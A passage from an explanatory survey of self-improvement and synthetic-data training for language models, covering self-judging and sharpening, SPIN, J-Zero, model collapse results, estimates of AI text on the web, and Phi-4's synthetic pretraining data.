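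The answers also more than doubled in average length. The win rates came from GPT-4's judgments, and judges tend to rate longer answers more highly, so length may explain part of the gain. The researchers also preferred the later models when they compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, but they too may have favored longer answers.

### Why judging can help writing

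Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p. When it sees one right and one wrong answer of its own, it picks the right one with probability q. If it writes two answers and keeps the one it prefers, the kept answer is right with probability

p² + 2p(1 − p)q

The first term covers two right answers and the second covers one of each. The gain over a single attempt is

2p(1 − p)(q − ½)

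Suppose a model writes two independent answers to a question, each with probability p of being right, and keeps the one it judges better. If exactly one is right, the model keeps it with probability q. With p at 30% and q at 80%, the kept answer is right 42.6% of the time. Fine-tuning on the kept answers teaches the model to do in one attempt what previously took two attempts and a comparison. There is no gain if q is 50%, because the model is then choosing at random, or if p is 0, because there is never a right answer to choose.

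The generation–verification gap is the difference between how well a model can check answers and how well it can produce them. Models often seem to be better at checking, but Sharma and colleagues cite evidence that they can be better at writing. The formula requires only that q be above 50%, so a model can improve by judging its own answers even if it is worse at checking. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time and picks the right answer in 70% of mixed pairs would gain 3.6 percentage points. However, the formula assumes that q is the same for every question, and a model with a consistent false belief will have a q well below 50% on some questions.

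### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a theory in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They argue that training a model on its own output can help, even if it adds no information, because the model may already contain information that is hard to extract. Training extracts it by shifting the model's probabilities towards the answers it already rates most highly, a process they call "sharpening".

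The rating could come from asking the model to judge its answers, but the proofs use the probability the model gives to the whole answer. The highest-rated answer can differ from the one the model tends to produce, because the model writes one token at a time and the most probable first token doesn't always lead to the most probable answer.

For example, suppose a model begins its answer with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. After "Yes" it has ten equally likely continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 6%. After "No" it has two, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, so the complete answers have probabilities of 36% and 4%. The most probable complete answer begins with "No", but choosing the most likely next word at each step produces one that begins with "Yes".

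The simplest generation–verification gap is between calculating the probability of a given answer, which is easy, and finding the most probable long answer, which can be extremely hard in the worst case.

One way to sharpen the model is to sample many answers, keep the one with the highest rating and fine-tune on it. Another is reinforcement learning with the logarithm of the starting probability as the reward. Under the first section's rule for the best policy with a KL penalty of weight β, this gives

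new probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + 1/β)

In the example, the probability of the favourite answer rises from 36% to 78% with β at 1, and to 95% with β at 0.5. Once it passes 50%, choosing the most likely word at each step always produces that answer. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a version that repeats the training in rounds, each using the latest model's probabilities to compute the reward. Two rounds with β at 1 would raise the favourite answer's probability above 99%.

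#### What the model must already be able to write

The central result of Huang and colleagues concerns how many samples this takes. It depends on the coverage coefficient,

C = average over prompts of 1 / (starting probability of the model's favourite answer)

If the favourite has a probability of 1% on every prompt, C is 100. If there are two prompts, and their favourites have probabilities of 50% and 0.1%, C is 501, because rare favourites dominate the average. Huang and colleagues prove that any method that only samples answers and looks up their probabilities needs, in the worst case, a number of samples at least roughly proportional to C. Fine-tuning on the best of many samples comes close to this minimum.

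So sharpening is practical only if the favourite answer already has a reasonable probability. For long answers C could be extremely large, although experiments that draw many samples from models suggest that it is often manageable. In theory, reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unfamiliar answers can avoid the dependence on C, provided that what the model learns from some answers carries over to others.

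The theorem is about the answers that a model rates highest, which may be wrong. In the example, training would make the "No" answer dominant even if it were false. To test how well the rating works, Huang and colleagues had seven models write 50 answers to each question in six problem sets and kept the answer each model rated most probable. Compared with taking the likeliest word at each step, this raised accuracy in 24 of the 42 combinations of model and problem set. The relative change in accuracy ranged from a 15% loss to a 127% gain. A model's confidence is therefore some evidence of correctness, but how much varies greatly between models and tasks.

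### SPIN and the word "self-play"

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) does not depend on whether a model can judge answers correctly, because it always treats demonstrations from a fixed dataset as better than the model's own answers (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024, *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*).

In each round, the current model pₜ writes an answer y′ to a prompt that has a demonstration y. The new model p trains to reduce the average of

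ln(1 + e^−m), where m = λ ln(p(y)/pₜ(y)) − λ ln(p(y′)/pₜ(y′))

This is DPO's loss with the demonstration as the winning answer and λ in place of β. The margin m grows when training makes the demonstration more likely relative to the model's own answer. The new model then generates the losing answers for the next round.

Training stops helping once the model's answers have the same distribution as the demonstrations. Any pair of answers is then equally likely to appear with the winner and loser swapped, so a change that gives one pair a margin of 1 gives the swapped pair a margin of −1. The losses are 0.31 and 1.31, which average 0.81. Leaving the model unchanged gives both pairs a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.69. The loss curve bends upwards, so any nonzero margin raises the average loss.

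The approach to this point also slows down. Under ideal conditions, a round of SPIN gives

new probability ∝ pₜ × (probability in the demonstrations / pₜ)^(1/λ)

Suppose 80% of the demonstrations give answer A, the model starts out giving A 50% of the time, and λ is 2. The model's rate rises to 67%, then 74%, then 77%, and never passes 80%, even if A is always the better answer.

Chen and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on the same demonstrations. Its average score on six standard tests rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds, with gains of 2.66, 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19. One more pass of ordinary fine-tuning instead lowered the score to 57.23, so the contrast with the model's own answers clearly helped. The shrinking gains fit the theory, but the researchers also cut the learning rate for the last two rounds and raised λ from 0.1 to 5 for the last one. Both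 changes make updates smaller, so the final gain of 0.19 can't show how close the model was to its ceiling.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of human demonstrations limits how good the model can become. In their experiment, OpenAI's Turbo models had written the dialogues in the dataset, so the limit came from those models rather than from people. The method was in effect a more thorough way of imitating OpenAI's models.

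"Self-play" describes SPIN only loosely. As in Go, the model faces an earlier copy of itself. But in Go, either copy can win, the rules decide the winner, and a winning strategy earns a reward even if nobody has seen it before. In SPIN, an answer counts as a loss even if it is better than the demonstration.

### J-Zero: training the judge as well

A fixed judge can also limit a model's improvement, because eventually it can no longer tell the model's better answers from its worse ones. *J-Zero* tries to improve the judge during training. It takes the labels from how each answer was produced, because using the judge's own scores could reinforce its biases.

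The system has a proposer, a solver and a judge, which gives each answer a score. The proposer earns more for varied tasks on which the solver scores badly, and the solver earns more for high-scoring answers. After each round, the judge trains on two kinds of pairs:

- The solver and the proposer both answer a task, and the solver's answer counts as better, because only the solver has practised answering.
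- The proposer splits a task into parts, the solver answers each part and the proposer combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than the solver's direct answer.

The second kind resembles AlphaGo Zero's use of search, where extra computation produced a better move for the network to learn. But finished Go games eventually corrected the network's mistakes, whereas nothing here checks whether the combined answer is really better. When Claude Opus 4.8 compared the pairs, it preferred the combined answer only 21.1% of the time in the first round, but about 70 to 80% of the time in later rounds. The solver's answer beat the proposer's 87.9% of the time at first and about 66% later, as the tasks got harder, so each kind of label was most reliable when the other was least reliable.

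The table gives average scores for Qwen3 4B:

| Method | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| R-Zero (majority vote) | 49.64 | 12.66 |
| J-Zero with a fixed judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| J-Zero | 54.38 | 20.81 |

R-Zero peaked after two rounds, whereas J-Zero was still improving after ten. A version of J-Zero with a fixed judge improved as fast as the full method for three rounds and then levelled off. It still achieved 82% of the full method's gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones, so training the judge was not the main source of improvement.

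Much of the rest probably came from the judge's existing knowledge. The judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model already trained on a large collection of preferences, although *J-Zero* describes the method as starting from "zero data". The solver could learn a lot from the judge before reaching the limits of the judge's knowledge. The experiments covered only solvers of up to 8 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the judge could keep ahead of a much stronger one.

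### Judging research proposals

Current models can still be poor judges when there is no quick way to check an answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least 2 points.

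The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other researchers. With 92 pairs, the test is too small to rank the models reliably. Random guessing has a standard deviation of about 5 points, so even 60% is less than two standard deviations above the 50% expected by chance. Almost all the other models were equally hard to distinguish from guessing, including some of the strongest at other tasks.

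If the researchers' choices were correct and half of all proposals were good, the earlier formula gives a rough estimate of how much these judges would help. Keeping the preferred proposal from each pair would raise the share of good ones from 50% to 55% with a judge that is 60% accurate, and to 63.5% with one that is 77% accurate.

But the researchers' choices may not be correct. Before discussion and filtering, their estimated agreement was only 53%, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. When both proposals addressed the same question, models may have given too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

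## Training on unselected model output: model collapse

All the methods so far separate better attempts from worse ones, even if only by a vote. Without any such selection, the average accuracy of the model in the first section's example stayed at 10%, but each round of sampling lost some of its rarer answers. When successive models train on earlier models' output, these losses can build up into what researchers call model collapse.

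Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, distinguish two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tails of the distribution, which are the rare cases in the original data. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

### The OPT-125m experiment

Their main test on language used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They first fine-tuned the model on the real articles. Then they cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write 64 tokens after each block, which gave an artificial dataset of the same size. The next model trained on this dataset and wrote another, and so on for nine generations. They ran the experiment five times with different random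 seeds.

They measured each model's perplexity on real articles it hadn't seen. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 34 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on other real articles.

In one version of the experiment, later generations saw none of the original data. Shumailov and colleagues reported a loss of 20 to 28 perplexity points, which would mean a perplexity of roughly 54 to 62 if they were counting from the first model's 34. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, read the curves in an earlier version of the paper differently. They describe perplexity rising, falling, and then levelling off 12.5 to 50% above the first model's, at about 38 to 51. On either reading, the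 last models still predicted the articles much better than OPT-125m had before fine-tuning.

In the other version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance got only slightly worse. This version also used ten passes over the data instead of five, so keeping some original data may not explain the whole difference.

The text changed more than the perplexity. Given a passage about medieval church builders, the first model continued writing about architecture, some of it invented. The fifth generation produced a list of languages, and the ninth wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Over the generations, the models produced more text to which the original model assigned a high probability, but also some that it would almost never have produced. Shumailov and colleagues suspected that repetition might be the cause, but penalising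 it roughly doubled the perplexity.

The researchers generated the text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random. This probably sped up the loss of rare wording, because beam search discards many unlikely continuations before the next model is trained on the text.

### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues attribute collapse to three kinds of error, which can add up from one generation to the next:

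- **Statistical approximation error** comes from finite samples. It would disappear with infinite data, and they consider it the main cause.
- **Functional expressivity error** arises when a model can't represent the data. For example, a single bell curve can't match data with two separate peaks. By itself, this error occurs only in the first generation, because the second has to match only a single bell curve.
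- **Functional approximation error** comes from the training procedure, which may not find the best model even with infinite data and a flexible enough network.

### How rare content disappears

Sampling error alone is enough to cause collapse. Suppose an item, such as an unusual word, makes up 0.1% of the original data, and each new model learns the exact frequencies in 1,000 samples from the last one. The probability that the item is missing from the first 1,000 samples is

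0.999^1,000 ≈ 37%

If the rare item is missing from the training data, the next model gives it a probability of zero and it can never return. If it survives, it faces a similar risk in every later round. The chance that it has disappeared rises to about 53% after two rounds, 73% after five and 84% after ten. An item that makes up 1% of the data has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being missing after the first round.

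Averaged across runs, the item's frequency stays at 0.1%, because in a few runs it becomes more common by luck. Every run eventually reaches a point where a single item makes up all the data. The chance that a particular item is the only one left equals its original frequency, so for this item it would happen in one run in 1,000.

Variety shrinks in a similar way when a model describes continuous data. Suppose each round fits a Gaussian (a bell curve) by maximum likelihood to 100 samples from the previous one. Maximum likelihood chooses the curve under which the samples are most probable, and its estimate of the variance is on average 1/100 too low. After 100 rounds, the average variance is

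0.99^100 ≈ 37%

of the original. A few lucky runs hold this average up, and the median run keeps only about 13%.

Shumailov and colleagues correct the bias in the estimate by dividing by 99 instead of 100. The average variance then stays constant, but the median still falls to about 36% of its original value after 100 rounds. They prove that the variance goes to zero in the long run with probability 1, and that the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the shrinking variance and the growing distance are separate problems. The distance grows because the centre of the curve drifts at random, and would grow even if the variance didn't shrink.

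Schaeffer and colleagues also estimate how long collapse would take. In the model with discrete items, the number of rounds before only one item is left is roughly proportional to the number of samples per round. Training sets contain trillions of tokens, so by this estimate people could train trillions of language models before total collapse.

But rare content would disappear much sooner. An item expected to appear once in a dataset has a 37% chance of being missing, whether the dataset has a thousand samples or a trillion. A larger dataset is more likely to include items that a smaller one would miss, but even rarer items are still at risk.

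### Replacing the data or keeping it

In these examples, each round's data replaces the previous round's. But older text stays on the web when a new model comes out, and developers can keep their old datasets. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when synthetic data accumulates alongside the original data.

Estimating an average shows why this matters. Suppose the true average is μ and the first batch of real data has an average of μ + e₁, where e₁ is sampling error. A model fitted to this batch generates a second batch centred on μ + e₁, which adds its own sampling error, e₂. If the second batch replaces the first, the new estimate is μ + e₁ + e₂, and every later round adds another full error. If the next model uses both batches, its estimate is

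[(μ + e₁) + (μ + e₁ + e₂)] / 2 = μ + e₁ + e₂/2

A third round gives μ + e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3. Each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so its error counts for less.

The errors are independent and have the same typical size, so their expected squares add up. If the first model's squared error is 1 unit, the error after five rounds is 5 units with replacement, but only

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + 1/25 ≈ 1.46

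when all the data is kept. However many rounds follow, the sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove this for linear regression.

They also consider a case in which each round discards the old data but generates a larger batch, to match the amount of accumulated data. The error then grows more slowly, but still without limit:

| Round | Data replaced | Replaced by growing batches | All data kept | Same amount of real data |
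| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.64 | 0 |

The last column is exact for an average and roughly right for regression. It shows that when synthetic data is added and nothing is discarded, the model is somewhat worse after ten rounds than at the start, despite having ten times as much data. Ten times as much real data would have cut its error by 90%.

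*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extends the bound to a large family of standard statistical models, including ones built on the normal, binomial and Poisson distributions, provided the datasets are large.

#### Experiments with language models

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories with 470 million tokens. In each round, the latest model wrote a new set of stories of the same size, and a new model trained from random parameters on either that set alone or everything so far. The table gives the loss on held-out original stories, where lower is better:

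| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, all kept | Round 4, replaced | Round 10, replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| 42 million parameters | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | – |
| 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

A temperature below 1 makes a model choose likely tokens more often. This made the decline far worse when new data replaced the old, but made almost no difference when all the data was kept. The first result supports the suspicion that beam search contributed to the OPT-125m results.

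The amount of data doesn't explain the benefit of keeping earlier data. When the 9-million-parameter model's data was entirely synthetic but grew at the same rate, its loss still rose to 2.18 by round 4. When earlier data was kept, loss improved slightly over round 1, but this is weak evidence that the models learned anything from the synthetic stories, because later models also trained for more steps.

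GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in TinyStories, so the experiment measures how well models preserve a fairly simple synthetic dataset. Human writing has many more rare features that training on model output could remove.

The results for images were less reassuring. When new synthetic data replaced the earlier data, a generator trained on photographs of faces eventually produced only one kind of face. When all the data was kept, its error still rose slowly, and it mostly stopped generating details such as glasses, although it could still reconstruct them in photographs. So a model's output can lose some rarer features even when its average error doesn't increase much.

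### When a small synthetic share is enough

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion: even 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. They study a single round of training on a mixture of real and synthetic data. For linear regression with plenty of data, the error is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the total number of examples, d is the number of inputs to the model and σ² is the noise in the data. The synthetic share is p, and c² is the average squared difference between the synthetic data's underlying answers and the true ones. More data reduces the first term but leaves the second unchanged.

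For example, let d be 100 and let σ² and c² both be 1:

| Total examples | No synthetic data | 1% synthetic | 10% synthetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.02 |
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| 100 million | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

Making 1% of the data synthetic has almost no effect with 10,000 examples, but with 100 million it makes the error about 100 times larger than it would be without synthetic data. The error is still tiny, because its floor depends on the square of the synthetic share. "Collapse" here means that more data stops reducing the error, so a model can collapse without getting worse.

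This doesn't contradict the π²/6 bound, because the two results make different assumptions about the synthetic data. In the regression studied by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the synthetic data is wrong only because earlier models were fitted to finite samples, so its errors are random and shrink as the samples grow. Dohmatob and colleagues hold c² fixed, so the synthetic data has the same systematic error however much of it there is.

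AI text on the web probably contains both sampling noise and factual errors that many models share. Sampling noise matters less as datasets grow, but the shared errors would keep appearing.

Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of original and synthetic children's stories. Even moderate amounts of synthetic data slowed improvement. The researchers expect the models to stop improving eventually, but these experiments show a slowdown more clearly than a plateau. When trained only on synthetic stories, larger models did better than smaller ones at first but worse beyond about 30 billion tokens, perhaps because they learned the synthetic data's errors more exactly.

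Giving synthetic data less weight helps in their theory, but with enough real data the best weight is close to zero. This result assumes that nobody can tell good synthetic examples from bad ones, so it does not apply when a filter can.

### Eight meanings of collapse

Some of the disagreement is about words. Schaeffer and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the accumulation experiments, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. The results above include an example of each:

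| What counts as collapse | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Error rises catastrophically | TinyStories with replacement at temperature 0.3 |
| Error rises at all | Regression with all data kept, from 1 to 1.46 |
| Error grows without limit | Regression with replacement |
| Variance shrinks towards zero | The refitted Gaussian |
| More data helps less than usual | Regression with 1% synthetic data |
| Distinct groups vanish or merge | The generator that produced one kind of face |
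| Rare content vanishes | The item with a frequency of 0.1% |
| Invented content appears | OPT-125m's later generations |

Researchers who define model collapse differently have drawn opposite conclusions from the same graph. In a 2023 study, Alemohammad and colleagues found that an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round of training and then levelled off. They counted any increase in error as collapse, and concluded that keeping the real data only delays the decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted only unlimited growth in error as collapse, and cited the same graph as evidence that keeping the real data prevents it.

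Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the alarming results mostly come from unrealistic conditions, especially replacement. They expect pretraining on web data to cause no catastrophic rise in error, but they expect models to lose some rare content. They can't say how much or how quickly. Their reading of the evidence seems reasonable, because the π²/6 bound limits only average error, which can stay almost constant while a model loses content that few people write about.

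Model collapse may most affect people with the least text online. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that it could occur earlier and more severely for low-resource languages and marginalised communities.

### When keeping the data is enough

The π²/6 bound was first proved for simple models, and the share of real data in an accumulating dataset falls towards zero. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, study how far the result extends. They consider models fitted by maximum likelihood, which is also the principle behind pretraining. Each round adds n synthetic examples to the data. If small changes in the parameters always produce small, predictable changes in the model's probabilities, along with some other standard conditions, then with high probability the parameters stay within about

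constant × 1/√n

of the truth after any given number of rounds, T. The number of examples per round has to grow with T, but only as fast as a power of its logarithm. Collapse is therefore avoidable in this setting even when almost all the data is synthetic.

They also prove that some such conditions are necessary. In one of their constructions, the real data is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first fitted model is nearly perfect, but it gives a probability of roughly 1/n to a distant region that contains no real data. The model then generates n examples, and the chance that at least one lands in that region is about the same however large n is. The next model can fit that example with an extremely narrow spike, which raises the likelihood so much that maximum likelihood training puts substantial probability there. The resulting model is far from the true distribution, even though its training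 set still contains all the real data.

Barzilai and Shamir call this construction artificial, and believe that neural networks mostly satisfy their conditions, at least approximately. That is less certain for large networks, because one condition requires every change in the parameters to have a measurable effect on the output, and large networks usually have many redundant parameters.

Another approach is to keep adding new human data. In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) prove a guarantee about the minimum rate at which it must be added. They argue that an earlier bound can be meaningless when a model chooses among very many possibilities, as language models do, because it measured the distance between two sets of probabilities as if they were points in ordinary space. Their proof uses a measure designed for probabilities and gives a different required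 ratio of human to synthetic data.

### How much of the web is AI text

The most careful estimate of how many web pages contain AI text comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The study examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers often use for pretraining, and corrected for AI-text detectors' errors. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

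AI text was less common on more central sites, meaning those that other important sites link to most. It appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most central group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages in the least central group, which includes many small businesses and personal sites. A developer who favours central sites would therefore collect less of it.

Other estimates range from 10% to 50%, largely because they measure different things. According to The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026), the Pew Research Center found strong signs of AI authorship on about 10% of pages in July 2026. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) covers only pages in English and uses one detector without correcting for its errors. Covering only English can't explain the lower figure, since Visokay and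 colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages. Pew may have missed more pages that AI had only edited.

Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. However, only 10 to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and Pew cautions that the dated pages are not a random sample.

The marketing agency Graphite classed 49.9% of new articles from the first quarter of 2026 as mainly AI-generated. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that this share has stayed near 50% for more than a year. The AI-generated share of all web pages can still rise as new pages are added, because people wrote most of the existing ones.

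The web is thus still comparable to an early round of the accumulation experiments, in which half the data was already synthetic by round 2. Unlike in those experiments, people often choose or edit AI text before they publish it, and this selection could help. But much of the AI text on the web comes from a few popular models, which could hurt because they may share the same errors.

### Whether deployed models have collapsed

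There seems to be no documented case of model collapse in a deployed model. In May 2026, Axios still described the feedback loop as something researchers warned about. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading companies already hold large collections of text from before AI writing was common, so they could return to that data if a newer dataset produced a worse model.

The rapid progress of the best models makes catastrophic collapse look unlikely, but it is weak evidence about whether models are losing knowledge of rare content. Much of that progress came from training with judges, which could hide a decline in the quality of pretraining data, and most tests measure common skills. If a newer model knew less about a small language or an obscure subject, AI text on the web might not be the cause, because training on human feedback also makes answers less varied and developers change many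 other things between models.

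## Selected synthetic data: Phi-4 and the value of a filter

Model collapse comes from training on whatever earlier models wrote. Developers who use synthetic data on purpose usually choose what the model writes about and discard some of the results. Microsoft's Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model released in December 2024, is a well-documented example. More than half of its pretraining data was synthetic, yet it beat its teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on tests of science and mathematics.

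### How Microsoft made the data

An earlier model in the series, phi-1.5, learned mostly from about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like text that a model wrote about 20,000 chosen topics, according to *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023). For Phi-4, Microsoft relied more on human-written passages and questions as starting points, or "seeds". Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, describe 50 types of synthetic dataset with about 400 billion tokens in total. Their methods included:

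- **Rewriting.** A model turned passages from web pages, books and code into exercises, discussions and reasoning tasks, then criticised and revised its drafts.
- **Voting.** A model answered questions from websites and forums several times each. Microsoft dropped a question if all the answers agreed (too easy) or none did (too hard or ambiguous), and otherwise treated the most common answer as correct.
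- **Working backwards.** A model read existing code and wrote an instruction that would call for it. Microsoft kept the pair only if code regenerated from the instruction closely matched the original.

Microsoft also ran tests on synthetic code, but the human material still mattered a great deal. Small errors in a seed could make the resulting documents much worse, and human-written questions worked substantially better than synthetic ones.

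One reason to rewrite good human text is that its order can be hard to learn from. A person may work out a solution and then put the answer in the first line. A model trained on that text has to predict the answer before any of the reasoning appears.

| Source | Share of training | Distinct tokens | Passes over the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Rewritten web pages | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
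| Web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Code (partly synthetic) | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Books, papers and similar | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

### Where Phi-4 beat its teacher

| Test | Phi-4 | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56.1 | 50.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 80.4 | 74.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 82.6 | 90.6 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 63.0 | 84.8 |
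| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.0 | 39.4 |

Leaked test questions probably don't explain the mathematics result, because Phi-4 also did well on an American school contest held after Microsoft had collected the model's training data.

A student can beat its teacher if it learns from the teacher's better answers. Suppose a teacher is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions and its errors are independent. The majority answer from five attempts is right 68% of the time, so a student that imitates the majority answers will beat a single attempt by the teacher.

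Phi-4 also learned from answers that didn't come from GPT-4o. After fine-tuning, it scored 47.3 on GPQA, below its teacher, GPT-4o. Microsoft then looked for single tokens that sharply changed the model's chance of reaching a known correct answer, and used DPO to make the helpful ones more likely. This raised the score to 53.6. A second round of DPO, with GPT-4o as the judge, raised it to 56.1.

Microsoft trained Phi-4 to decline questions it couldn't answer, which lowered its SimpleQA score and makes the model look worse than it is. But synthetic data does seem to be a poor source of facts. In a side experiment, Abdin and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic data alone. It scored 12.1 points higher than the similarly sized Phi-3 on HumanEval but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. When rewritten web pages made up half of the data, the TriviaQA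 gap shrank to 7.7 points.

### Three kinds of synthetic data

"Synthetic data" can mean text that a model rewrote, text from a stronger model, or a model's own selected output. They give the learner different things:

| Data | New information for the learner | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewritten human text | Facts and arguments from the source, in a form that may be easier to learn | The source, and the rewriter's accuracy |
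| Distillation from a stronger model | Some of the teacher's knowledge and skills | The teacher, unless a filter picks out its better answers |
| The model's own selected output | The judge's choices | The judge, and what the model can already write |

The judge's choices contain little information. If the judge keeps one answer in ten, its choice adds at most log₂ 10 bits, or about 3.3, per kept answer. By contrast, a rewritten page could contain dozens of facts that the learner has never seen.

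These kinds often overlap. When a strong model rewrites a page for a weaker one, it may add some of its own knowledge. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite web pages for models with 300 million parameters. They started with 200 million tokens of real text and made up to 32 rewrites of each page, producing about 18 times as much new text. This improved the models' predictions of other web pages as much as having 1.48 times as much real data would, though the gain was levelling off. Inserting explanations between the parts of each original page worked better, matching 1.80 times as much real data. Kim and colleagues argue that distillation doesn't explain all of the gain, but they didn't test a generator trained only on the same 200 million tokens.

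### How much synthetic data to use

Developers now rewrite web text on a large scale. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Arcee's models, about 6.5 trillion of them by rewriting web text. The largest model trained on 17 trillion tokens in total.

Studies disagree about the best proportion of synthetic data. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text alone. Textbook-style text that a model wrote from keywords did notably worse alone, and in small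 runs its best share of the mixture was often under 5%.

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) instead had models turn web pages into tables, tutorials, question-and-answer lists and mathematics problems. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) tested new documents made without distillation from a stronger model.

| Study | Synthetic shares tested | Best share |
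| --- | --- | --- |
| Kang and colleagues, rewritten text | 0 to 100% | About 30% |
| Niklaus and colleagues | 10 to 90% | 60 to 80% |
| *Continually self-improving AI*, 3 billion parameters | 0, 12.5 and 25% | 12.5% |
| The same, 6 billion parameters | 0, 12.5 and 25% | 25%, the highest tested |

The disagreement probably comes partly from the tests. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predicted human-written text, while Niklaus and colleagues used 12 benchmarks, some of which resemble the formats of their synthetic data. Turning pages into tables raised one reading-comprehension score by 18.7 points over a leading web dataset but lowered scores on common sense. For all four formats, mixing in web text gave a better average score than synthetic text alone, though the difference was tiny for the mathematics-problem format.

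*It's All Training* (2026) is more optimistic about training only on synthetic data. It reports that its small models, which start at 56 million parameters, learn more per token than comparable open models. The paper calls its data SYNTH. When Niklaus and colleagues tested a 2025 dataset with the same name, however, it scored 10.0, while the best web dataset scored 13.8.

Using a larger model to generate the data didn't reliably help. Kang and colleagues found that a generator with 70 billion parameters was no better than one with 8 billion, and Niklaus and colleagues found that about 1 billion was usually enough.

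The best-looking data wasn't always the most useful either. When Niklaus and colleagues asked for mathematics problems with solutions, a small Qwen3 model followed the format every time, while SmolLM2, an open model of the same size, wrote a complete solution only 68% of the time. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's data performed better. Its data was much more varied: among 1,000 samples from each model, Qwen3's most common opening appeared 115 times and SmolLM2's only 3 times. A filter that checked each document for a complete solution would have kept more of Qwen3's data, because checking documents one at a time doesn't detect repetition across them.

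### Filtering for many rounds

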